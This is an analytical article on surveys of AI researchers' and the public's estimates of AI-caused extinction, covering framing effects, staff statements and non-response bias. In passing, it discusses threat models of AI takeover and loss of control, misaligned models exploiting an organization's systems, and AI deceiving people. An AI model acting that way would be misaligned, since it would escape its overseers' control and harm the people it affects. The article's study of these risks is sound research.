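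Even allowing for the other causes, the difference from ESPAI is large. A quarter of ESPAI's respondents gave 1% or less, whereas no estimate in the Summit results was below 5%. Three quarters of the Summit respondents gave an estimate higher than ESPAI's median. Although they agreed that the risk is serious, their estimates varied more than ESPAI's. The middle half runs from 14% to 50%, a range of 36 percentage points, compared with 24 in ESPAI.

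It is unclear how much of the 25% is extinction. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they said might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if there were no humans like today's. Two people who expected the same future could therefore have answered differently.

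Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who gives human extinction about a 25% chance if AI takes over. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance that AI takes over in the next decade and human extinction follows.

The organizers also asked where the field should direct more effort. Of the 59 respondents, 43 wanted more work on preventing people from using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent dictatorship. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less on preventing misaligned AI from taking over. The question was about additional resources, and it makes sense to direct these to a smaller danger if few people are working on it. The answers therefore don't show that respondents considered a human takeover more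 likely than an AI takeover.

### Company staff in the surveys

Employees of frontier AI companies can see models before the public does, and some of them decide how to build the next ones, but they are a small part of every sample. Bensinger's 2021 survey gives an early indication of what some of them thought, because it breaks down answers by employer. On the question about AI not doing what its deployers intended, OpenAI staff had a mean of 21% and a median of 26%. Among everyone who named an employer other than MIRI, including OpenAI, the mean was 28% and the median was also 26%. Safety researchers at OpenAI therefore gave estimates similar to those of researchers at universities and nonprofits.

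This evidence is thin because those 22 people were spread across several organizations, so a single answer could move the OpenAI figures considerably. Seventeen more respondents gave no employer, and nobody said they worked at DeepMind, although Bensinger had invited its researchers too. He had also asked for responses only from people who worked on long-term AI issues, so the survey doesn't measure the views of the engineers, salespeople and managers who make up most of an AI company.

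ESPAI's respondents work at both universities and companies, but comparing academic and industry respondents would not isolate the staff of frontier companies. The industry group covers any business whose employees publish at the main conferences, from chip manufacturers to banks. Frontier-company researchers are also probably underrepresented, as Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) notes.

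Reaching more frontier researchers would barely change ESPAI's overall result. If AI Impacts had heard from another 75 in the 2024 round and their average was 30%, adding them to the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question would have raised the mean from 18.2% to 18.8%. The missing researchers matter mainly to someone who wants to know what people at the frontier believe, or who thinks their knowledge of unreleased models should give their estimates extra weight.

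Studies that recruit specialists in AI risk can still include few staff of AI companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study of 272 experts, nearly all of whom had worked on AI risk for at least two years. Only nine worked at a frontier AI company, about 4% of those who gave their type of employer.

Interviews offer more detail than surveys, though they can't establish how common a view is. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 experts about whether AI could take over AI research and speed up its own improvement. Those from frontier companies regularly discussed this possibility with colleagues, and their superiors encouraged them to. The academics were consistently skeptical.

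The study suggests that both culture and proximity to the most advanced systems may explain this divide. How much weight outsiders should give to the views of company staff depends on which matters more. Their concern is extra evidence about AI if they are reacting to results that academics haven't seen, but if they are picking up the opinions of the people around them, many worried employees provide little more evidence than one.

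### Named estimates from September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic prompted several current and former company researchers to state their views publicly. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports Evan Hubinger's estimate, and TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) adds a statement by Samuel Marks. Marks, who was speaking in a personal capacity, leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, or supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

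Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published interviews with twelve people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. They include Geoffrey Irving and Neel Nanda, whose estimate appears in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, issued his own warnings as he joined the company's board. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes one of these warnings.

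| Person | Position | Probability | Outcome | Deadline or condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | Anthropic | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Within the next decade | CBS News |
| Neel Nanda | Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None given | The Jerusalem Post |
| Geoffrey Irving | Formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None given | SMARTmania |
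| Samuel Marks | Anthropic | "Could happen" | Extinction or similarly bad outcomes | In the next few years | TheWrap |
| Jacob Coxon | Formerly OpenAI and Anthropic | "Could" | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | TheWrap |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI board | "Meaningful risk" | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | In the very near term | Chivers |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI board | "I expect" | Permanent loss of control | If humans build superintelligence without more robust alignment | Axios |

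Only three of these statements include a number, and two of those are lower limits. Hubinger's "more than 10%" would be true whether he believed 11% or 60%. Averaging the numbers would therefore be meaningless, even if they all referred to the same outcome and period.

Hubinger's estimate also depends on a forecast about technology, because he considers the risk from present models low and worries about superintelligence arising from AI that improves itself. If he gave such a system a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, and nearly all of his 10% came from it, he would be assuming about a 20% chance that it kills everyone once it arrives.

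Hubinger's concern is compatible with Anthropic's safety reports because he was estimating the risk over ten years, while the reports cover existing or soon-to-arrive systems. According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, the company's August assessment described a low risk of its models becoming misaligned in a way that let them exploit a powerful organization's systems. It also described a low risk of catastrophe from AI carrying out its own research, although the company was less confident about the latter than before.

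Christiano's two statements are about loss of control, and in the conditional one he doesn't say how likely he thinks the condition is. He added that if humanity lost control of superintelligence, "most people could die", which is short of extinction. His 2023 estimate of about 50% covered the ten years after humanity builds powerful AI, so it is hard to tell whether he has become more worried since then or just thinks those ten years are now closer.

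Coxon warned in an interview with the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Exec Admits 'We Do Not Yet Have A Plan'*. That is even earlier than his date for human extinction, but the two dates are consistent because people might lose control of AI years before it killed anyone.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He could have meant extinction, a dictatorship or a disaster from which humanity would recover, so his estimate isn't directly comparable to Hubinger's.

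Many more employees have expressed concern without giving a probability. According to CBS News, more than 1,300 staff of AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026 asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatures are better evidence of widespread concern than a few interviews, but they can't be turned into a p(doom), because somebody might sign out of fear of extinction, cyberattacks or job losses, or because they think it's sensible to be able to slow development even if nobody ever needs to.

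### Why volunteered statements are not a sample

If ten of a company's 100 employees give doom a 50% chance and the other ninety give it 2%, the median is 2% and the mean is 6.8%. If only five of the most worried employees speak to journalists, the public hears five estimates of 50%, which are sincere but far higher than most employees would give. The public estimates could also be too low, if worried employees were afraid to speak and only their less worried colleagues gave interviews.

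Palisade acknowledges that its interviews are not representative. SMARTmania reports that the organization found people through its own contacts, that those who agreed were mostly people with something to say, and that safety team members are overrepresented. Palisade also broadly agrees with Coxon. It had published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded, so the published views may not represent those of everyone it interviewed. Only one of the 12 people, Jeffrey Ladish, had worked at Anthropic, and he had already left.

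Financial interests could lead employees to give higher or lower estimates. Many own shares in their company, and critics suspect that frightening claims make its products look more powerful. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that some also suspect OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting regulation that would protect them from smaller competitors. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations on AI, said that some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" before the companies sell shares to the public. But an employee could just as easily lower their estimate for fear that talk of extinction would scare off investors or lead to a ban.

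Coxon's case is some evidence against the marketing explanation. He told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, and so had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) notes that he still owns shares in OpenAI. Giving up money makes it more likely that he believes what he says, but it doesn't make him a better forecaster. In her Palisade interview, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind sensibly encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI lab pays her.

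Loyalty and reputation probably push public estimates down. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers choose moderate wording for the press while expressing fear in private. Bensinger similarly argued in 2021 that researchers sound sober if they call a risk small but worth worrying about, but sound like cranks if they call it likely. He also thought that people might keep high estimates to themselves to avoid starting a panic. Since Hubinger's post reached millions of people, researchers who want attention for their cause have had a stronger reason to publicize high estimates.

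Hiring affects who can be surveyed at each company. Coxon joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, and others with the same worries will have done the same. He says that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well, while many at OpenAI have not fully taken them in. If he is right, the companies' average estimates could differ even if nobody changed their opinion after being hired. Within any company, a safety team attracts worried people, and its members may also find it easier to believe in a danger that makes their work important.

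Marks adds that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. That could be because they know more about unreleased models, because people who take the risk seriously founded the companies, or because worried juniors leave before they are promoted and only the most committed remain. If Marks is right, statements by team leaders and executives would overstate the average employee's concern. But he was describing his impression of colleagues, who may speak more openly to a safety researcher if they share his fears.

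When worried employees resign, a company's remaining staff look less worried. In the imaginary company, if the five employees who speak out also resign, the mean estimate falls from 6.8% for all 100 employees to 4.5% for the 95 who stay, although no one has changed their mind. Such resignations also draw a lot of attention to former staff. Fortune (2026) counted at least four earlier notable cases since 2023 in which staff of frontier AI companies resigned over safety or issued a collective warning.

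Some people with a high p(doom) stay, however. Nanda gives extinction at least a 10% chance, which he calls "ridiculously high", and says he would quit if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risk. Staying at an AI company therefore doesn't imply a low estimate. The best way to find out what staff believe would be an anonymous poll of all employees at each company, including those outside the safety teams, that most of them answered. Even then, employees would have to trust that their managers could not identify them.

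## How question wording changes the answer

In the 2023 ESPAI, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome like human extinction, depending on the question. Wording can matter far more among the public. In one study, asking the question differently lowered college graduates' median estimate for extinction from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

A framing effect is a change in answers caused by wording, response format or context when people are estimating the same thing. Asking for odds such as "1 in 20" instead of percentages such as "5%" should make no difference, so if it does, at least one set of answers is wrong. Adding a deadline changes the event being estimated, so the answers ought to change too, and that change is not a framing effect. Real cases are often hard to classify because survey designers rarely change one thing at a time.

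### Three versions of the extinction question

Each ESPAI respondent got one of three extinction questions at random: a general one, one about humans failing to control AI, or one limited to the next 100 years. The table gives the 2023 results from Grace and colleagues for these three questions and for the long-run question, which everyone received.

| Question | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
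|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, general wording | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction, control wording | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction, dated wording | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Long-run impact, "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

As in 2022, the control version had the higher median even though it covers a narrower event. Different people answered each version, so no respondent contradicted themselves. In the general group, 47% gave 10% or more, so the median was 5%, while 51% did in the control group, just enough to move the median to 10%.

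A four-point difference could easily be due to chance, because the margin of error on the difference between groups of this size is almost five points. Only about 150 people answered each version in 2022, so that result adds little.

If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that the control wording describes a way for AI to cause extinction, while respondents to the general question have to think of one themselves and may not come up with a convincing one. People often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than the broader event that includes it, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. Some respondents may also have thought mainly about whether humans will be able to control AI, which comes first in the sentence, and less about whether extinction would follow.

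The dated version got fewer high answers than the general one. The six-point difference is in the expected direction and larger than chance would usually produce, yet both medians were 5%. Comparing only the medians would miss this probable difference, and would suggest a doubling in another comparison where there may be no difference at all.

The deadline had a small effect, considering that it excludes everything after about 2123. Perhaps researchers expect most of the danger to come before then, or perhaps many of them barely noticed the deadline. Either way, the median researcher gave at least 5% in every version AI Impacts asked. To be consistent, anyone who gives at least 5% for the next hundred years, or for loss of control alone, must also give at least 5% for AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment at any time and in any way.

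### One estimate or five shares

The long-run question asks respondents to divide 100% among five outcomes. In 2023, the median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 5%, the same as for the general extinction question. Grace and colleagues take this as a sign that respondents mostly had extinction or disempowerment in mind when they thought of extremely bad outcomes. But the mean for the "extremely bad" outcome was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question.

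A difference in who answered can't explain this, because nearly everyone who got the general extinction question had also answered the long-run question. The general question had the higher mean, but if anything the long-run question should have, since respondents had to assume when answering it that HLMI will exist. Suppose someone thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of arriving and would then have a 10% chance of causing extinction, and that weaker AI couldn't cause it. They should answer 10% to the long-run question and 8% to the general one.

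The format probably accounts for much of the gap. A respondent who puts 30% on the worst of five outcomes has only 70% left for the other four, and may notice that they also find a good outcome plausible. A respondent asked only about extinction can answer 30% without assigning probabilities to the other outcomes. The extinction question also came at the end of the survey, when some respondents had just spent several minutes thinking about the dangers of AI.

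Some respondents could consistently have given a higher answer to the extinction question. One might fear AI that is much weaker than HLMI but good at designing pathogens. Another might consider permanent disempowerment bad but not extremely bad, and so leave it out of the worst category.

Dividing 100% among a list of outcomes has the advantage of making each person's probabilities add up, but the result depends on how the survey's designers drew up the list. People tend to give every option some probability, so a list with three bad outcomes and one good one would probably have produced a higher total for the bad outcomes.

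The choice of question can also change the apparent trend. The mean for an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of researchers giving it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Taken alone, these figures suggest that researchers became much less worried in the year ChatGPT became popular, but the medians did not change.

Format has an even clearer effect on timelines. In 2023, the pooled forecast reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years among respondents who named years for fixed probabilities, and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities for fixed years. Respondents were split at random and both formats described the same event, so the difference is a framing effect. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. A survey of the same population that used only one format could have reported 2040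 or 2057, depending on the format.

### Examples of rare events

The largest framing effect comes from a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, who surveyed 912 college graduates to compare them with the experts and superforecasters in a forecasting tournament. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI.

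Karger's team then ran a follow-up survey with people from the same sample. This time, the team first gave participants examples of improbable events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. The median for extinction from any cause was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower than 5%.

The two answers are too far apart for anyone to plan sensibly using both. At 5%, extinction this century is 15,000 times as likely as the death by lightning in the example, but at 1 in 15 million it is only one-fiftieth as likely.

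People tend to enter whole percentages, and even 1% is 150,000 times as high as 1 in 15 million. But the lower number isn't necessarily what people believed, because an example about lightning hints at what sort of answer the researchers expect, and "1 in X" encourages people to type a long string of zeros. Because the team introduced the examples and the new format together, the comparison can't show which mattered more. Testing each format with and without the examples, in four separate groups, would separate the two effects. Another group could see examples of common events, such as rolling a six, to test whether those raise the estimates.

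AI Impacts doubts that the experiment undermines its survey results. It knows of only one observation of the effect, and says that even if the effect is widespread, the lower answers may not be more accurate. It also argues that if comparisons with rare events permanently lowered estimates, people who thought about AI risk long enough would come across such comparisons and become much less worried. In ESPAI, respondents who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents.

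The last argument is the weakest because people who already worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, so they could have higher estimates than their colleagues even if thinking had lowered them. AI Impacts makes a stronger point about the many answers above 10%, which are unlikely to come from people trying to express a tiny probability. Still, Grace and colleagues accept that examples of rare events might lower their respondents' estimates too, though they think expertise in AI and training in quantitative subjects could make the effect smaller. Repeating the experiment on AI researchers would test this.

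For now, the public's percentages are almost useless as absolute measures of how likely people think extinction is. They may still be useful for comparisons, such as checking whether a group that answers the same question every year is becoming more worried.

Examples don't always change the answers. In 2023, when AI Impacts asked how much society should prioritize AI safety research, half of the respondents saw an additional example of such research, about bias in AI systems, but it made no difference to the answers. Respondents chose from five options between "much less" and "much more", which left them far less room to be swayed than if they had been writing in a very small number.

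### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted the answers into topics by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only 3.4% of the 3,718 answers the team analyzed mentioned existential risk. The most common topics were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and job loss (7.1%).

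Karanam, who did most of the sorting, considers this a corrective to the media's focus on extinction, and the question in the article's subtitle is followed by "Our survey suggests not". The survey is good evidence that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry. But it is compatible with a median p(doom) of 5% or 10%, because researchers can worry about extinction while worrying more about something else. If 100 researchers all gave extinction a 10% chance, but were certain that AI would flood the internet with lies and named misinformation as their main worry, the median p(doom) would be 10% even though none of them named extinction.

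The 3.4% also depends on how the team defined its categories. Another 4.0% of answers were about alignment and control, and 1.0% were about humans losing their agency. Someone who wrote that AI might escape human control may well have been thinking of extinction. Together, the three categories cover at most 8.4% of answers, and probably less, because an answer could count towards several topics (the percentages for all topics add up to about 137%).

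Open questions mostly measure what people think of first. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes a survey in which the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, asked Americans and Dutch people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of the Americans and 11% of the Dutch included AI. The others may still think AI poses a risk, since they could name only three causes and may not have thought of it. A list of possible causes has the opposite problem, because people can select a danger they had never considered before.

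The risks people worry about most can differ from those they consider most severe, even when they choose from a list. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports a study in which 272 experts picked the three AI risks that concerned them most out of 24. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by concern, but twentieth when experts rated how severe the harm from each risk was likely to be. Some of that difference may arise because everyone chose three concerns, while only people with relevant expertise rated the severity of each risk. But people can also reasonably be more concerned about a moderate harm they see every day than about a disaster that may never happen.

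### How bad a catastrophe has to be

The same 272 experts gave estimates that could easily be mistaken for an alarming p(doom). They judged 18 of the 24 risks to have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 if organizations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. The mean estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities, such as designing weapons or deceiving people, and 12.8% for false or misleading information.

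These numbers are high partly because the study uses a low threshold for catastrophe. An outcome counts if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial damage, or comparable harm to something like democracy or privacy. A hundred billion dollars is roughly a thousandth of the world economy's annual output. An expert could therefore be certain that false information will cause a catastrophe by 2030 and still have a p(doom) of zero. According to the study, Karger and colleagues used a threshold of 800 million deaths, and forecasts for 2030 in such tournaments were much lower, between 0.01% and 0.35%.

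The experts may have been imagining different catastrophes. Some may have focused on money because it is easy to count, and others on deaths. According to the study, its thresholds might not be equally serious, since a permanent dictatorship could be closer in severity to a hundred million deaths than to one million, and small changes to the thresholds could have moved some risks above or below 10%. The 18 estimates cannot be combined into a single figure for AI because one disaster could count under several headings.

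The estimates also depended on the assumed response to the danger. When the experts assumed that organizations and governments would take practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%. The study didn't specify the precautions, to avoid anchoring the experts on details, so one might have pictured strict regulation while another pictured voluntary testing.

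A question's definitions can also fail to cover what it asks about. The study asked about harm to AI systems themselves, but its severity scale covered only harm to humans and their institutions. The experts' comments showed that they had understood the question differently, and the study left the results out of its main charts.

Vague wording also affects questions about the most extreme outcomes. Attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security interpreted "disempowerment" in different ways. ESPAI's extinction questions use the same word, and AI Impacts concedes that reporting the results only as a "risk of extinction" can be misleading. It adds that "extinction" and "disempowerment" might bring different causes to mind. Respondents may associate extinction with a weapon or a pandemic, and disempowerment with a gradual transfer of decisions to machines. Someone who finds only one of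 these plausible could give very different answers depending on which word they noticed.

### Whether the questions assume the danger

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the 2023 ESPAI after reading its questions. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, 2024) that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher believes. He argued that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He would have preferred a careful analysis of each risk to a survey about how much to worry.

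Dietterich is right that a probability conditional on HLMI overstates the risk for someone who doubts that HLMI will ever exist, and a headline that dropped the condition would misreport that person's view. But among the questions about extinction or similar outcomes, only the long-run one assumes that HLMI will exist. The three extinction questions let respondents lower their answers if they think AI will never become powerful enough. The long-run question also had the lowest share of answers at or above 10%, so the assumption can't explain why ESPAI's results were alarming.

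His broader complaint, which is harder to dismiss, is that asking about extinction at all suggests that it is worth considering. A respondent who has never thought about it may type 5% to seem open-minded. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that it is important to know whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask them. That is a good reason to ask, but the question may still influence the answer.

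AI Impacts replies more directly in its FAQ, which says that half of the respondents got questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey first mentioned extinction. The wording also didn't stop a quarter of respondents in 2022 from giving an extremely bad outcome a probability of zero. Because AI Impacts chose at random who would get the questions about everyday risks, it could check whether those people gave lower estimates. It could also ask about a danger that nearly all experts consider negligible. If researchers gave that danger 5% too, Dietterich's suspicion would look justified.

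Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey but later regretted it. He objected that its questions invited speculation about extinction without specifying the mechanism, the AI's capabilities or the timeframe. More detail would make the answers easier to interpret, but it might not make them lower or more careful. The control wording is more specific than the general wording about how extinction would happen, and respondents gave it, if anything, slightly higher estimates.

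Dietterich also doubted that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before answering, and noted that the survey doesn't ask them to justify their predictions. The framing effects support his doubt, since someone who had worked out a detailed forecast of AI progress would be unlikely to change it by 17 years because of a question's format.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

Even when a survey question is well worded, the results can mislead if the report describes a different question from the one asked. This happened in 2025 with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), in which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. The institute originally reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match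 the rapid scenario.

In fact, participants had estimated what percentage of LEAP's panelists would say in 2030 that the rapid scenario best described what had happened. Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, spotted the mistake. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then set out why the difference matters.

A forecast about a panel combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. In titotal's example, a forecaster thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance of happening. If it happens, she gives the panel a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" as its most common answer, and if it doesn't, she still gives the panel a 20% chance of choosing it by mistake. The probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is then:

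0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 ≈ 0.36

Reporting her answer as a forecast of AI progress would put her belief at 36% when it is 23%. The two numbers would be guaranteed to match only if she thought the panel could not be wrong.

LEAP's question was even less direct, because it asked forecasters to predict the share of the panel that would choose an answer instead of asking for a probability. Suppose a forecaster expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 10% to choose it otherwise. If she gives rapid progress a 19% chance, she should expect about 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" on average. Another forecaster could also answer 23% because he is sure that progress will be moderate but expects about a quarter of the panel to exaggerate it, and the published average doesn't show which of these beliefs lay behind the forecasts.

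The best answer also depends on how the institute scores it. LEAP penalizes the square of each error, so the first forecaster's best answer is the average, 23%. If LEAP penalized the size of the error rather than its square, her best answer would be 10%, the share she expects in the more likely case.

Few people would work all this out in the middle of a long survey. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and nothing at the end reminded participants what they were estimating. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The answers therefore probably mix forecasts about AI with forecasts about the panel, in unknown proportions.

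The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It defended the design on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute will be able to count the panelists' votes and reward accurate forecasts. Karger, who works at the institute, added that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the error did not affect the results much. titotal considered both points reasonable and noted that the problem affected only one of 18 questions. He still recommended also asking people directly for the probability of rapid progress, and using the question about the panel only for scoring.

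Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves, because even the slow one included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Participants who expected less progress had no option to say so, and describing that much progress as slow may have made the faster scenarios seem more plausible.

It is especially tempting to replace questions about extinction with questions about other people's opinions, because no one would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction. Events with disputed definitions, such as the arrival of AGI, create the same temptation. Anyone who treats a forecast that a panel will declare AGI as a forecast of AGI itself assumes that the panel would recognize AGI when it arrived and would not announce it too early.

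## Who answers and how much that could shift the results

In the 2024 ESPAI, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing extinction or something similar. But nine out of ten researchers whom AI Impacts invited didn't reply, and the survey can't directly measure their views. If they are more or less worried than the people who replied, the 51% figure is too low or too high for the whole group, an error called non-response bias.

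Survey organizers also shape the results by deciding who counts as an expert and which experts to invite. ESPAI counts anyone who published at one of six leading venues in a given year. The University College London (UCL) survey, reported in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), used a broader definition, counting anyone who had posted a paper in any of four AI-related categories of an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024. This covered 165,226 people, including scientists from other fields who use AI and social scientists who study it.

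The choice of experts can greatly affect a survey's results when groups disagree. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of the 25 interviewees considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more skeptical than the other interviewees, so a panel of only academics might have produced a smaller majority.

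The invitation list itself adds little bias to ESPAI. For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 authors and found email addresses for 92% of them. Some emails bounced, but the invitation reached about 85% of the authors. By contrast, organizers of safety specialist surveys usually pick each person they invite. Bensinger, for example, chose roughly 117 people, so his results depend heavily on whom he considered to be working on long-term AI risk.

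### Comparing response rates

The table gives response rates for seven surveys. Grace and colleagues supply the counts for the 2019 survey and the NLP survey.

| Survey | People contacted | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2019 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2020 | 135 | 75 | 56% |
| Bensinger, 2021 | About 117 | 44 | 38% |
| NLP Community Metasurvey, 2022 | 6,323 (target population) | 327 | 5% |
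| ESPAI, 2023 | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| UCL, 2024 | 99,516 | 7,595 | 8% |
| ESPAI, 2024 | 19,874 | 2,052 | 10% |

These response rates aren't strictly comparable, because each team decides what counts as a response. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for the UCL survey, counting everyone who started it. Only 5,318 people (5.3%) completed it, and the team analyzed 4,260 of those responses (4.3%). The last figure matches the 4% AI Impacts cites when comparing the UCL survey unfavorably with its own. ESPAI counts anyone who answered at least one question. Counting only people who reached the end would give a 2023 rate of 14%, still well above UCL's.

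ESPAI's response rates are normal for such a large survey, though its results could still be biased. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but the predicted rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. The two surveys of safety specialists have the highest response rates in the table, probably because many invitees knew the organizers or cared about the subject, but their results are the least informative about AI researchers in general.

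A low response rate creates room for bias without showing that there is any. With a 10% response rate, the average estimate among everyone invited is:

0.1 × respondents' average + 0.9 × non-respondents' average

Respondents to the general extinction question in the 2024 round gave a mean estimate of 18.3%. If non-respondents would have given the same mean, the low response rate would not bias the result. If they would have averaged 10%, the mean for everyone would be 10.8%. With a 56% response rate, the same difference would lower the mean only to 14.6%. The error therefore depends on how much non-respondents' views differ as well as on how many people don't reply, and the response rate measures only how many don't reply.

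### What a 10% response rate allows

Suppose AI Impacts invited 1,000 researchers in the 2024 round and 100 replied. Of those 100, 51 gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or similar disempowerment, and 49 gave less. Here, "worried" means anyone who would give at least 10%.

If none of the 900 non-respondents are worried, 51 of the 1,000 people invited are worried, or about 5%. If all the non-respondents are worried, the total is 951, or about 95%. Without further assumptions about the non-respondents, the true share could be anywhere in that range.

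Neither limit is remotely likely, so it is more useful to calculate how much the two groups' response rates would have to differ for a given true share. If the true share is 25%, 250 of the 1,000 researchers are worried and 750 are not. The 51 worried researchers who replied are 20.4% of their group, and the 49 others who replied are 6.5% of theirs, so worried researchers would have to be about three times as likely to reply. The table repeats the calculation for other shares.

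| True share of worried researchers | Share of them who replied | Share of the others who replied | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51% | 5.4% | 9.4 |
| 25% | 20.4% | 6.5% | 3.1 |
| 40% | 12.8% | 8.2% | 1.6 |
| 51% | 10% | 10% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 8.5% | 12.3% | 0.7 |

Only a very large response bias could turn a field in which one in ten researchers is worried into a sample in which half are. The median is much more sensitive to bias, because only 51% of respondents were worried enough to give a p(doom) of at least 10%. If worried researchers were just 9% more likely to reply than the others, they would make up less than half of everyone invited, and the median for that whole group would be below 10%.

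The median for all invited researchers would be much lower only if the response bias were much larger. According to the quartiles Hanania reports, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less. For half of all invited researchers to have estimates that low, those with higher estimates would have to be three times as likely to reply.

### AI Impacts' checks for bias

Worried researchers might reply more often. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly argued that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently if they had. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also raises the possibility that expert surveys overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

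In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so the survey could exaggerate the likelihood of both. This would happen if people who expect AI to have modest effects tend to ignore the survey.

Because the invitation was vague, researchers who read nothing else couldn't have declined because of the survey's questions about extinction. But the 2023 emails also named some of the organizers, gave their affiliations, and linked to earlier rounds, so a curious recipient could have worked out that the survey would ask about extinction. Recipients could also still have declined because they find forecasts of AI progress pointless.

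Recognizing the organizers doesn't seem to have had much effect on whether researchers responded. In 2022, AI Impacts tried invitations with different logos, including that of MIRI, which is pessimistic about AI. Every combination of logos had a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders. The team also varied other parts of the invitation, so this was not a careful experiment, but a large effect would probably have been visible. However, with each round, more researchers will have taken the survey before or read about its results in the press.

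Payment gives people who don't care about the subject a reason to take part. Before the main 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another random 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered it to everyone. But $50 is worth less to a highly paid engineer than to a graduate student, so payment can reduce the bias toward people who care about the subject while adding a bias toward people who earn less.

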